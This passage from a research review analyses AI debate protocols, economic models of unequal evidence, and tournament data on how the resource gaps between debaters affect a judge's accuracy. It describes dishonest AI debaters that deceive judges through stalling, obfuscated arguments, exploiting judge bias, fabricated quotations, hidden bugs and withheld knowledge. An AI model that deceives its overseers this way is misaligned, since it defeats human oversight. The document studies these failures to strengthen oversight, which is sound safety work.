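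The sampling protocol is close to the best possible under its assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that if every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* human answers to reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, where ε is below one half. For 95% reliability with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the minimum is 58 answers, and the protocol uses about 190.

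The proof holds even if they can see the whole tree, choose each question in light of earlier answers and talk to Alice as much as they like. Better cross-examination or a cleverer way of choosing branches therefore could not greatly reduce the number of questions needed. An honest Bob with unlimited time to think would face the same limit, unless he could learn about human judgement without asking.

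That exception may be important. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. Real people's answers follow patterns, which a debater could learn. In other areas of complexity theory, protocols became much more powerful once researchers used the internal structure of a calculation instead of only its outputs. The paper's authors doubt that those methods could work for human judgement, because they would require something like reading its source code. They leave open whether Bob could exploit the limits of Alice's abilities, or whether a weaker assumption about human judgement would help.

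### How the two protocols compare

The guarantee in prover-estimator debate concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then picks the best reply to it. Bob may need a different reply for each strategy Alice might choose. In the sampling protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each side whatever the other does.

The protocols also differ in whether their guarantees apply to each question. Prover-estimator debate limits Alice's average reward over a set of questions, so she can still answer most of them honestly and lie about a few on which Bob's probabilities are poor. The sampling protocol gives Bob a minimum chance of catching her on each question, including the one that matters most to her.

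| | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What an honest Alice must do | Find a stable argument and answer any sub-claim in it | The same |
| What an honest Bob must do | Give probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth | Calculate the odds, sample, and repeat of the order of ρ^*d* times |
| Bob's best strategy | Depends on Alice's | The same against every Alice |
| Where the guarantee holds | On average over questions | On each question |
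| Dishonest Alice with far more compute than Bob | Not covered | Covered |
| Dishonest Bob with far more compute than Alice | Covered | Covered |

A Bob who estimates can handle only a few sub-claims at a time. In Theorem 6.1, splitting a claim into 99 parts would multiply the computation required by 2²⁹⁷, or more than 10⁸⁹. The number of sub-claims matters much less in the sampling protocol, where Bob can easily handle 99 parts.

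Neither protocol reduces what an honest Alice must know. If she has good reason to believe an answer but can't defend some of its sub-claims, a dishonest Bob can steer the debate towards those. So when the honest side is making the case, a resource gap can still cause it to lose.

### Evidence that fails together

The 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper included a theorem about how to make arguments stable. If every human judgement in an argument is supported by enough independent pieces of evidence, Alice can rest each judgement on a majority vote of those pieces, so a few errors will not matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned that asking the judge more questions cannot establish independence. The July 2026 version no longer includes the theorem.

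A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, analyzes evidence that only looks independent. Suppose each of 99 pieces of evidence is wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that a majority are wrong is less than one in 10⁷⁰. But if all 99 rely on the same faulty source, they are all wrong at once, so the majority is wrong 1% of the time however many pieces Alice adds. Spot checks of single items would show the same 1% error rate in both cases.

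Weaker correlations between errors also limit what more evidence can achieve. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two errors, even a billion pieces of evidence are worth no more than 100 independent ones. The post's author says no specialist had checked the argument, but these results follow from standard formulas.

The post suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates and distrusting the vote when it is too high. Small correlations are then tolerable in some cases. For example, if each piece of evidence is wrong 1% of the time and the correlation is 0.01, the post's inequality implies that a very large vote is wrong at most about 0.04% of the time. But Alice chooses the evidence, so she could build up a record of low correlation and then exploit a shared flaw that nobody had thought to measure. More compute would give her more chances to find such a flaw.

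Sampling deals with part of this problem. If 66 papers all rely on a bad dataset, all 66 sub-claims that the papers are correct are false, and Bob is certain to pick a false one at that level. The lie goes undetected only if the judge also misses the flaw in the dataset. Random sampling cannot correct an error that the judge would make about every item.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner describes a judge who consistently rates cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. Alice writes the sub-claims and chooses which to pursue, so she could steer the debate towards claims this bias affects. Irving agrees that systematic bias is a big issue. He describes debate as a faster way to carry out a large process of human judgement, so it may not help if bias would spoil the full process. Some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of bias, but he considers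 this future work.

### True arguments that are too fragile

Both protocols can reject a true claim because its supporting argument is fragile. Elizabeth Barnes, who helped identify the obfuscated arguments problem, points out in the same comments that the protocols therefore exclude arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Much software is also fragile, since one faulty function can break a program.

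The case for the stability requirement is that fragile arguments are suspect when they depend on uncertain human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to a common practice in medicine and other sciences, where researchers combining many studies drop them one at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. For software, they suggest that Alice supply enough tests to make a strong case together, even if Bob doubts each one. A mathematical proof can be fragile and still be perfectly reliable, but a program can often check the proof without a debate.

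Developers can also accept more fragile arguments if they run more checks. Raising the maximum ρ from 4 to 10 in a debate with three levels would increase the number of runs needed for 95% confidence from about 190 to about 3,000. With those extra runs, an honest Alice can defend a wider range of true claims without losing the protection against liars.

Rejecting a sound argument can still be a serious problem if a developer needs an answer and the only honest argument for it is fragile. A team under pressure might then raise the limit without doing the extra runs, which would also weaken soundness.

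### Whether this settles obfuscation in practice

Barnes praised the technical work on prover-estimator debate but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the AI Security Institute's debate safety case, asked why, and suggested that many people should see it as significant news if obfuscation now threatens only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem, since a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then ignore many honest arguments too.

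Barnes added that the protocol does not solve the examples she and Christiano had originally given. In their RSA example, the liar's argument fails if any one interval contains a factor, and the honest proof that the quick test works fails if any one step is wrong, so a low limit on ρ rejects both. Barnes and Christiano had wanted a way to accept the honest proof and reject the liar's argument, and had already concluded that a judge could trust an argument that stays correct unless it has many flaws. The new protocols turn that conclusion into precise rules and guarantees, but they do not show that most true answers have such an argument.

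Barnes sees some grounds for optimism, since obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most questions and the honest human debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed with her overall assessment. He said that later debate experiments had been too underpowered to detect obfuscation, and he hoped for more trials with people and for datasets designed to provoke it. Barnes wants such trials to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, because it could improve slightly on a baseline without addressing the problem.

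In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models with prover-estimator debate, using reading-comprehension questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob began as copies of the same Llama model, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 or 8 billion in others. Stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, acted as the judge. Training updated Bob after every batch of debates, rewarding probabilities that matched the judge's rulings, and updated Alice after every fifth batch.

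Neither debater clearly learned. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and his probabilities did not become steadily more accurate. Alice's average reward stayed near or below zero, and her behaviour hardly differed from the original model's. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob gave almost everything a probability of about one half.

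Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training cannot teach models the behaviour that the theory's rewards are meant to produce, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their experiment is too limited to establish this, because an Alice who cannot split a claim coherently does not meet the theorem's conditions, and even the largest model they trained was tiny by 2026 standards. They acknowledge that their debates were shallow and that they did not measure obfuscation. Their results do show that writing the right rewards into a training program is not enough to produce a competent Alice or Bob.

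Guan and Hou recommend first testing the judge's reliability, then testing the quality of Alice's sub-claims, then training Bob alone, and finally training Alice and Bob together. Their experiment didn't test a resource gap, since the debaters started from the same model. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* reports no experiments, so its stronger guarantee for a challenger with fewer resources is still only theoretical.

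## Economic and game-theoretic models of unequal evidence and unequal spending

Economists modelled judges who depend on interested parties decades before anyone proposed AI debate. Their models leave out most of the computation that complexity theorists count, but they can include a judge who knows that one side is better equipped and adjusts for it. In models of evidence, resources help a party find facts, and a resource gap that the judge knows about can make verdicts more accurate. In models of litigation as a contest, resources make a party more persuasive, so the richer side wins more often whether or not it is right.

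### Why silence counts against the informed side

Many economic models assume that a party can hide evidence but cannot forge it. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) surveys this work and illustrates the assumption with a pianist. Someone who can play a sonata can prove it by playing or hide it by banging on the keys, but someone who can't play can only bang on the keys.

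Suppose an AI coder can prove its program's test score, from 0 to 100, and wants the judge to think well of the program. A coder with a score of 100 will show it, so the judge can infer that a silent coder scored 99 or less. A coder with 99 then gains by showing its score too, and the same reasoning applies to each lower score, down to zero. Economists call this unravelling. A judge who assumes the worst about anything left unsaid learns the true score without an opposing party.

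Unravelling fails if the coder may not have run the tests, because an innocent coder may also be silent. In a model that Ben-Porath and colleagues trace to Ronald Dye's work in 1985, the judge gives a silent party a score between the worst and the average. If all scores are equally likely and 90% of coders have test results, the judge should treat silence as a score of about 24. If only 30% have results, the score is about 46. Silence therefore counts more against a party that is more likely to have evidence. Some legal rules on missing evidence rely on the same reasoning.

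The judge may need less of this suspicion when there are two opposed parties. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that a sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition between the parties, and that competition is generally not enough if the judge is neither. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for much of what the judge lacks, because each side wants to show what the other would hide. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' presentation of the result, both parties know the truth and can prove any part of it. A party without the resources to find the evidence does not meet that condition.

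### A known gap and an unknown one

A small model shows what happens when one party is more likely to find proof than the other. The world is in one of two equally likely states. A wants the judge to believe it is in the first, and B wants the judge to believe it is in the second. When the first state holds, A finds proof of it with probability 0.9. When the second holds, B finds proof of it with probability 0.3. Neither party can produce proof of a false claim.

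If either side shows proof, the judge's decision is easy. If both are silent, either the first state holds and A failed to find proof, which happens 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.1), or the second state holds and B failed, which happens 35% of the time (0.5 × 0.7). The judge should therefore rule against A, and will be wrong in 5% of all cases. If A and B each had a 0.6 chance of finding proof, the two explanations for silence would be equally likely and the judge would be wrong in 20% of all cases. The average chance of finding proof is 0.6 in both versions, but the judge is wrong much less often when the parties are unequal.

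The result depends on the judge knowing who is better informed. If the judge wrongly thinks B is better informed and rules against B when both are silent, the error rate rises to 35%. A naive judge who infers nothing from silence and tosses a coin is wrong 20% of the time.

| When both are silent, the judge | Honest A wins | Honest B wins | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules against A, the better informed side | 90% | 100% | 95% |
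| Tosses a coin | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Rules against B by mistake | 100% | 30% | 65% |

Putting the burden of proof on A fully protects an honest B, even though B can rarely prove anything. If A lies, it always loses despite its resources, because there is no proof to find. The judge errs only when A is honest but its search for proof fails. If the judge mistakenly puts the burden on B, a lying A wins 70% of the time.

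In *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994), an arbitrator setting compensation cannot verify what either side knows, so unravelling does not force the sides to disclose everything. The arbitrator can instead follow a simple rule, adjusted for how well informed each side is likely to be. In the small model, a judge who is 80% sure that A is better informed can rule against A when A is silent and be wrong 11% of the time on average, compared with 20% when the parties are equal. A dishonest debater with a large budget would therefore like the judge to think it has a small one. In AI debate, the developer could give the judge each side's compute budget and list of tools, whereas courts can seldom learn such things about litigants.

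Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an adversarial procedure, in which the parties make their cases, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, because a well-placed burden of proof lets the arbitrator learn from contests that look inconclusive. In the small model, an arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 60% of the time in either state is right in 80% of cases. The adversarial procedure is equally accurate with two equal parties but reaches 95% with unequal ones.

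The small model also implies that B's evidence adds nothing if A cannot forge evidence. If B's chance of finding proof fell from 0.3 to zero, the judge would still be wrong only 5% of the time, because B already wins whenever A is silent. But suppose a dishonest A can produce a convincing fake half the time, and only real proof from B exposes it. The error rate then rises to 22.5%. If B could find proof 90% of the time, the judge could bring it back to 5% by ruling for A unless B produced proof. A weak opponent is therefore harmless only where the judge can trust the evidence. AI debaters do fabricate evidence (the critic in Kenton and colleagues' study invented quotations), so these results apply best to debates in which software checks every quotation or test result.

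### What a party without evidence can do

A party with no evidence can sometimes win because of the order of play. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe an example, based on work by Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi, in which two lawyers dispute the amount of damage. Lawyer 1 wants a high figure and has no evidence. Lawyer 2 wants a low figure and has a separate document to disprove each false figure, but may show only one. Lawyer 1 names a figure first. The judge accepts it unless Lawyer 2 disproves it, in which case the judge accepts Lawyer 2's figure.

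If the true damage is $40,000 and Lawyer 1 claims $60,000, Lawyer 2 disproves the claim and proposes a very low amount. If Lawyer 1 claims $40,000, Lawyer 2 has no document to disprove it. Lawyer 1 therefore does best by telling the truth, and the judge learns the right amount even though Lawyer 2 holds all the evidence. But this requires Lawyer 1 to know the true amount and Lawyer 2 to be able to refute any exaggeration. If Lawyer 2 had no document against $60,000, Lawyer 1 could claim that amount and win.

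A party without evidence can also question the other side. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) extends Shin's approach to parties who choose how hard to search for evidence. There is always one piece to find, which favors the correct side 70% of the time in the paper's numerical example. Half the time there is also a second, conclusive piece. A plaintiff who finds both may show only the first. A defendant who has found nothing can't contradict it, but can cross-examine the plaintiff to suggest that something is missing.

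Even without cross-examination, the burden of proof in the model creates an evidence gap. Both parties face the same search costs, but the plaintiff loses if neither shows any evidence, so the plaintiff searches harder and finds the evidence 86% of the time, compared with 50% for the defendant. If a developer puts the burden of proof on one AI debater, training might likewise make that debater search harder.

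Allowing cross-examination on its own makes verdicts worse on average. The defendant chooses the harshest line of questioning that can still persuade the judge. In the example, 85% of plaintiffs who withheld evidence fail the questioning, but so do 44% of those who withheld nothing. After a failed answer, the judge considers both sides equally likely to be right, so ruling for the defendant corrects as many errors as it creates. Both parties also search less for the evidence, so their chances of finding it fall to 79% and 31%.

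Fluet and Lanzi find that letting the plaintiff's own lawyer ask further questions reduces errors for any given amount of evidence. Some plaintiffs who hid evidence escape, but more of the honest ones recover. The plaintiff still has less reason to search for evidence than without cross-examination, so the overall effect depends on whether the drop in errors outweighs the drop in searching. In AI debate, a challenger with little evidence could be useful as a questioner if the other side can reply. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from the solver improved judging, which is consistent with this.

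### Selective evidence and the cost of searching

A naive judge, who does not allow for each side's selection of evidence, may still reach the right answer if both sides search equally hard for favourable evidence. Luke Froeb and Bruce Kobayashi made this argument about juries in *Naive, Biased, yet Bayesian* (1996). Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the jury must estimate that figure. The plaintiff and the defendant each toss it 300 times in private. The plaintiff shows only the heads and the defendant shows only the tails, so the jury sees 210 heads and 90 tails and correctly concludes that 70% of tosses are heads.

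Both sides are selective, but selection costs more for the side the facts do not favour. The plaintiff gets a head every 1.4 tosses on average, while the defendant needs 3.3 tosses for each tail. This is an economic counterpart to the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The result holds only if both sides toss equally often. Each side stops when another toss is no longer worth its cost, so they toss the same number of times if they have the same amount at stake and pay the same price per toss. If the plaintiff pays five times as much per toss, both sides still spend the same total, so the plaintiff gets a fifth as many tosses. When the defendant tosses 300 times and the plaintiff 60, the jury sees 42 heads from the plaintiff and 90 tails from the defendant, and its estimate falls from 70% to 32%. A difference in what the parties stand to gain also skews the estimate.

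The assumption that both sides need equal effort to produce evidence fits AI debate poorly. A coder that has already explored the whole repository can produce another favourable fact with very little effort, while a reviewer that starts with the changed lines must search for each one. A dishonest debater that can write a plausible false argument without searching also avoids the extra work that would otherwise give the truthful side an advantage.

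Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare an adversarial court, which relies on the most favourable piece of evidence each party produces, with an idealised inquisitorial court, which averages a sample. They find that neither is always better. The adversarial method can favour the party that gathers more evidence. In a hypothetical house valuation, each appraisal is equally likely to fall anywhere within $10,000 of the true value, and the court takes the midpoint between the seller's highest appraisal and the buyer's lowest. If both commission 19 appraisals, the midpoint is right on average. If the seller commissions 19 and the buyer only three, it is $2,000 too high on average.

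Even unlimited appraisals would raise the seller's advantage only to $2,500, because no appraisal is off by more than $10,000. A court that knew how many appraisals each side had commissioned could also subtract the expected error. With AI debaters, there may be no such limit on how misleading the best of a million arguments can be, and the judge sees only the argument the debater chose.

### Litigation as a spending contest

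Jack Hirshleifer and Evan Osborne took a more direct approach in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (2001), making the chance of winning depend on both merit and effort. In the simplest form, the truthful side's chance of winning is

*F* · *x* / (*F* · *x* + (1 − *F*) · *y*)

where *x* is its spending, *y* is the opponent's, and *F* is the strength of its case, measured as its chance of winning when both spend the same. With *F* = 0.7 and equal spending, it wins 70% of the time. If the opponent spends five times as much, its chance is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or 32%. This is the same result as in the coin example, because spending there bought tosses at a constant price.

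In this formula, a side's odds of winning are its odds on merit alone multiplied by the ratio of its spending to its opponent's. Elo ratings, which score the skill of AI debaters, use the same arithmetic with skill in place of money. The stronger a side's case, the more its opponent must outspend it to make the outcome a coin toss. The opponent must spend 2.3 times as much when *F* = 0.7 and 19 times as much when *F* = 0.95.

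The formula assumes that five times the money has five times the effect, which is probably too pessimistic. If persuasion grew only with the square root of spending, an opponent spending five times as much would reduce the truthful side's chance of winning from 70% to 51%. Only experiments can show which relationship holds for AI debaters. The formula also ignores the possibility that a judge notices the spending gap and corrects for it.

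Contest models and evidence models differ on what happens when both budgets rise equally. In the contest formula, doubling both *x* and *y* changes nothing. Economists call this kind of spending rent-seeking, and *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* (Parisi, 2002) applies the term to lawsuits. In the small evidence model, raising both sides' chance of finding proof from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces the judge's error from 20% to 5%. A developer could run the same debates at two budget levels to see which model fits. If accuracy doesn't improve when both debaters get more compute, the extra compute is probably going into persuasion.

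Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial trials achieve any given level of justice at a lower social cost. Inquisitorial trials may still be better, because the state controls all investigative spending, while adversarial spending depends mainly on private wealth and can be very unequal. A developer can combine the two advantages by running an adversarial debate and setting both budgets. This control is weaker if the debaters come from different companies, or if one of them learned during training what persuades the judge.

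### Feature debate

The judge's limited time plays a larger part in models written specifically for AI debate. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the world as a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. Two debaters who know every feature propose answers to a question about a quantity that depends on them, and take turns revealing one feature each, up to *N* per debater. The judge updates correctly on the revealed features but ignores that the debaters chose them strategically. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

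If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the honest debater wins, because either debater can reveal them all without help. If it depends on *N* + 1, the result can be as wrong as possible. Suppose a program is safe only if all 11 of its components are safe, and each debater may reveal ten. The honest debater can't finish the proof, and the dishonest one only has to avoid revealing the component the honest one left out. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because the two sides need different amounts of argument.

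A dishonest debater can make this worse by stalling. It raises an unlikely problem, and the honest debater must use its turns to show that something else fixes it. Suppose each debater has ten turns, and each objection takes one turn to make and five to answer. Two objections then use up all of the honest debater's turns. Equal turns favor the dishonest debater in such a debate, and an honest debater that also had less compute would be further behind.

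Debate works better when each feature is independent evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, and each debater shows its strongest pieces. Suppose the judge starts undecided, ten pieces support the truth, four support the lie, and each piece doubles the odds for its side. If both debaters show all their pieces, the odds are 2⁶, or 64 to 1, in favour of the truth. If the honest debater can find only three of its ten pieces, the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the lie. A limit of four pieces per side leaves the judge undecided even if both debaters know everything, because the honest debater can't use its extra pieces. Limits on length therefore keep a weak honest debater from being outnumbered, but also remove a strong one's advantage.

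Kovařík and Carey did not analyse unequal debaters, but they expected stronger debaters to win even from worse positions, and losing ones to complicate the debate in the hope of a lucky result, as people do in Go. They suggested studying this by giving two copies of one search program different budgets. They also suggested detecting a failing debate by reversing the speaking order and checking whether the rewards change significantly. A developer could apply the same test to resources by swapping the two budgets. If the verdict follows the larger budget, it is weak evidence of which answer is true.

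### Rules that reward having more true arguments

A judge may be able to learn which side has more evidence without seeing most of it. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who asks two economists whether raising the minimum wage has tended to help productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist and eight support the other, but the politician doesn't know which economist has the 32. The politician has time to check only four examples from each, and both can easily supply four.

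The solution is to announce an arbitrary preference in advance. If the politician favours examples from countries with seven-letter names, the economist with more examples is more likely to have some. The preference has nothing to do with wages, but how well each economist meets it indicates how much choice they had. There are 35,960 ways to choose four examples from 32 and only 70 ways to choose four from eight, so a four-to-one advantage in examples becomes an advantage of about 514 to one in possible submissions.

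How well this works depends on what the economists know about each other. If each knows which examples the other has, the politician can mark a small random share of possible submissions as preferred and pick a random winner for each pair of preferred submissions. The economist with 32 examples will have an average of about 162 preferred submissions, and the other will usually have none or one. The better-supported economist can therefore almost always find a submission that beats anything the other could offer, and Heckett and Conitzer prove that this economist wins more than 99.99% of the time.

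If the economists can't see each other's examples, the politician can rank all possible submissions at random and choose the economist who submits the higher-ranked set. Each economist submits their highest-ranked set, and the wrong one wins 70 times in 36,030, or about 0.2% of the time. This private-information rule is also very accurate here, but it improves more slowly as the advantage grows. Its error is roughly inversely proportional to the ratio of the economists' possible submissions, and Heckett and Conitzer show that no private-information rule can do better in general. With common knowledge, the error falls faster than any fixed power of that ratio.

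These rules measure how many arguments each side can produce, so a side can win because it has a larger research budget rather than a better case. Suppose the economist with the less supported view finds all eight of its examples. With the random ranking, an honest opponent that finds only 16 of its 32 examples wins 96% of the time. If the honest opponent finds eight, each side wins half the time, and if it finds six, it has 15 possible submissions against 70 and wins 18% of the time.

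More options can even hurt the honest side. In Heckett and Conitzer's example, based on rock-paper-scissors, the debater who should lose has one move and the debater who should win has only the move that beats it, so the right side always wins. If the right side has all three moves instead, it can no longer infer its opponent's move from its own options, and no rule can reduce the error below one in six. When both sides know each other's options, extra options for the right side never increase the error. An honest debater may therefore benefit more from seeing its opponent's evidence than from getting more of its own.

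The common-knowledge rule also takes a lot of compute. In the wage example, each economist has about 65 million conceivable submissions, and which one wins depends on what the opponent could submit. Heckett and Conitzer assume that both sides find their best strategies, but a debater with the right evidence could still lose if it has too little compute to find its own.

### When the debaters know different things

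Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, asks how much a second model adds if it knows things that the first does not. Young compares this two-model setup with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a single model learns to score well against written principles. Young represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a mathematical space, and the ideal answer as a single direction. A model's score, from 0 to 1, is the length of the part of the ideal direction that its knowledge covers.

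If *K* is the better model's score by itself and η is the relevant knowledge that only the other model has, the advantage of debate is

√(*K*² + η²) − *K*

Suppose *K* is 0.8. If η is 0.6, debate raises the score to 1, an advantage of 0.2. If η is 0.1, the advantage is only about 0.006. If the models know the same things, η is zero and debate adds nothing. Young concludes that debate between copies of one model has no benefit, whereas Irving and colleagues saw identical copies as an easy way to match the debaters.

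Young's example of a "one-sided" case, in which only one debater has knowledge of a better answer, isn't one-sided, because each debater has half of what the ideal answer needs. Both models' knowledge includes a first direction, but only A's includes a second and only B's includes a third. The ideal answer combines the second and third equally. Each model alone scores 0.71 and together they score 1, so the advantage is 0.29. Young also notes in the proof that A has information that B lacks "and vice versa".

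Under this formula, debate cannot improve on the better model if only one model has relevant private knowledge. For debate to produce a gain, the other model must have relevant knowledge that the better one lacks. The better model must then have at least as much relevant private knowledge, or it would not have the higher score. The example becomes one-sided if the ideal answer combines the shared direction with A's private one. A then scores 1 alone, B scores 0.71, and debate adds nothing.

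Young also shows that rivalry can prevent the models from pooling their knowledge. If pooling scores 1, playing safe scores 0.7, and a debater earns a bonus for arguing its own side, both debaters stop sharing once the bonus exceeds 0.3. A debater rewarded for winning may therefore withhold the knowledge that made the second model worth adding.

Under this formula, a reviewer is worthless if the coder already knows everything it knows. But Young assumes that the judge scores every answer perfectly and that training has already made each model give its best answer, so there is no dishonesty to catch. In a real code review, the coder may know about a bug and hide it. A reviewer that reports the same bug adds nothing to the two models' combined knowledge, but it gives the judge information that the coder withheld. The formula leaves out the value of checking the coder, which is the main reason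 to use a reviewer with fewer resources.

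## Tournaments between stronger and weaker AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament between 20 AI debaters of very different strengths. They found that telling the truth is an advantage, especially for stronger debaters. But their headline accuracy figures come from debates between equals, and their match results suggest that a much stronger liar usually beats a weaker honest debater.

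### How the tournament worked

The debaters debated questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), which the judge had not read. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. They argued for three rounds of at most 150 words each and could quote from the story. Software checked every quotation and showed the judge which ones were genuine.

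The team built the debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They made some versions stronger by using more compute on each argument. In best-of-N, the debater drafts N versions of an argument, and a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which also judged the tournament, picks the most persuasive. In critique-and-refinement, a critic writes several criticisms of a draft, and the debater rewrites it using the most helpful one. Best-of-N produced stronger debaters than critique-and-refinement.

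Researchers call debates between different debaters cross-play, and debates between copies of one debater self-play. The tournament consisted of 40 cross-play matches, each covering 291 questions. In every match, the two debaters swapped sides, so each argued for both the true and the false answers. Debaters mostly met opponents of similar rank, so one side won more than 70% of the time in only five matches.

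### What a rating gap means

Khan and colleagues summarised the results with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings *A* and *B*, the chance that the first one wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. Every 100 points of rating advantage multiplies a debater's odds of winning by about 1.8, so a 400-point advantage multiplies them by ten.

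Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately for arguing the true answer and the false one. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the true answer, and the difference grew with their overall skill. This supports the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it only compares each debater with itself. When a weak honest debater meets a strong liar, the result depends on the weak debater's rating for telling the truth and the strong debater's rating for lying.

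An honest debater's average win rate can hide how often the judge is wrong when the stronger debater lies. Suppose that defending the true answer is worth 100 Elo points to any debater, and that one debater is 200 points more skilled than the other. If the weaker debater is honest, it is 100 points behind overall and wins 36% of the time. If the stronger debater is honest, it is 300 points ahead and wins 85% of the time. The average is about 60%, only slightly below the 64% that an honest debater would achieve against an equally skilled opponent.

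The same calculation for other skill gaps gives these results:

| Skill gap (invented example) | Accuracy when the weaker side is honest | Accuracy when the stronger side is honest | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 100 points | 50% | 76% | 63% |
| 200 points | 36% | 85% | 60% |
| 400 points | 15% | 95% | 55% |

The weaker debater, when honest, is more likely to lose than win if the skill gap is larger than the advantage of arguing for the truth. In real debates, that advantage also depends on the debater, the judge and the kind of question.

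### How often the stronger liar won

The published results give one win rate per match, which appears to be an average over debates in which the debater defended the true answer and those in which it defended the false one. They don't show directly how often a stronger debater won with the false answer, but we can work out a minimum. In the most lopsided match, the stronger debater won 86.5% of the time on average. Even if it won every debate in which it defended the true answer, it must have won at least 73% of those in which it defended the false one.

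These are the five lopsided matches, as judged by GPT-4-Turbo:

| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger side's average win rate | Its minimum win rate with the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | 86.5% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 4 drafts and 8 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 2 drafts | 82.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, 32 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 8 drafts | 81.9% | 63.8% |
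| GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1 draft | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Claude 2.1, 4 drafts and 8 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, 16 drafts | 72.5% | 45.0% |

In the first four matches, the judge would have done better by tossing a coin whenever the weaker debater was honest. The stronger debater probably won more often when lying than these minimums, because it is unlikely to have won every debate in which it was honest. In the invented example with a 200-point gap, the stronger debater wins 74% of the time on average, so it must win at least 49% of the debates in which it lies. It actually wins 64% of them.

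A more capable judge did not make these matches closer. The team also had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same transcripts. In the most lopsided match, the stronger debater's average win rate was 86.5% with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 78.7% with Claude 2.1 and 70.5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge of debates between equals because it was better at recognising a good argument, but when the debaters are unequal, the better argument may be for the false answer. GPT-4-Turbo had also helped to select the drafts and critiques, which may explain part of the difference between the judges.

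### The headline accuracy comes from equals

In Khan and colleagues' best-known results, human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo judges 76% of the time, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate. In all these debates, both sides were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, each choosing from 16 drafts. Their finding that stronger debaters make judges more accurate also comes from strengthening both sides together. This is a good reason to give both debaters more compute, but it doesn't show what happens if only one gets more.

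When these debaters were equally skilled, judges were right 76% of the time, which by the Elo formula means that arguing for the correct answer gave an advantage of about 200 points. The skill gap between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, each with 16 drafts, was also about 200 points (their ratings were 141 and −60, averaged over the three AI judges). Arguing for the correct answer helps a weaker debater less, so an honest GPT-3.5-Turbo would probably lose to a lying GPT-4-Turbo slightly more often than not. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions and judges.

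The ratings may not carry over to human judges. People judged debates in which two weaker debaters each argued against a copy of themselves. As expected, the judges were less accurate than with GPT-4-Turbo, but they were about equally accurate with both weaker debaters, even though AI judges had rated one 139 points above the other. A developer who uses an AI judge to measure the skill gap between debaters may therefore misjudge how large the gap will be with a human judge.

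The human judges' mistakes also suggest how a resource gap could do harm. The team read every debate in which a human judge chose wrongly, and found that the honest debater picked poor quotations in 67% of them. It often left out a passage from the story that would have settled the question. In 26%, it failed to respond properly to its opponent. These honest debaters were as strong as their opponents, so an honest debater with less time to search the story would presumably miss more.

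### Best-of-N as a compute gap

Some matches were between two versions of the same model that differed only in the number of drafts. They are the closest thing in the tournament to a pure compute gap:

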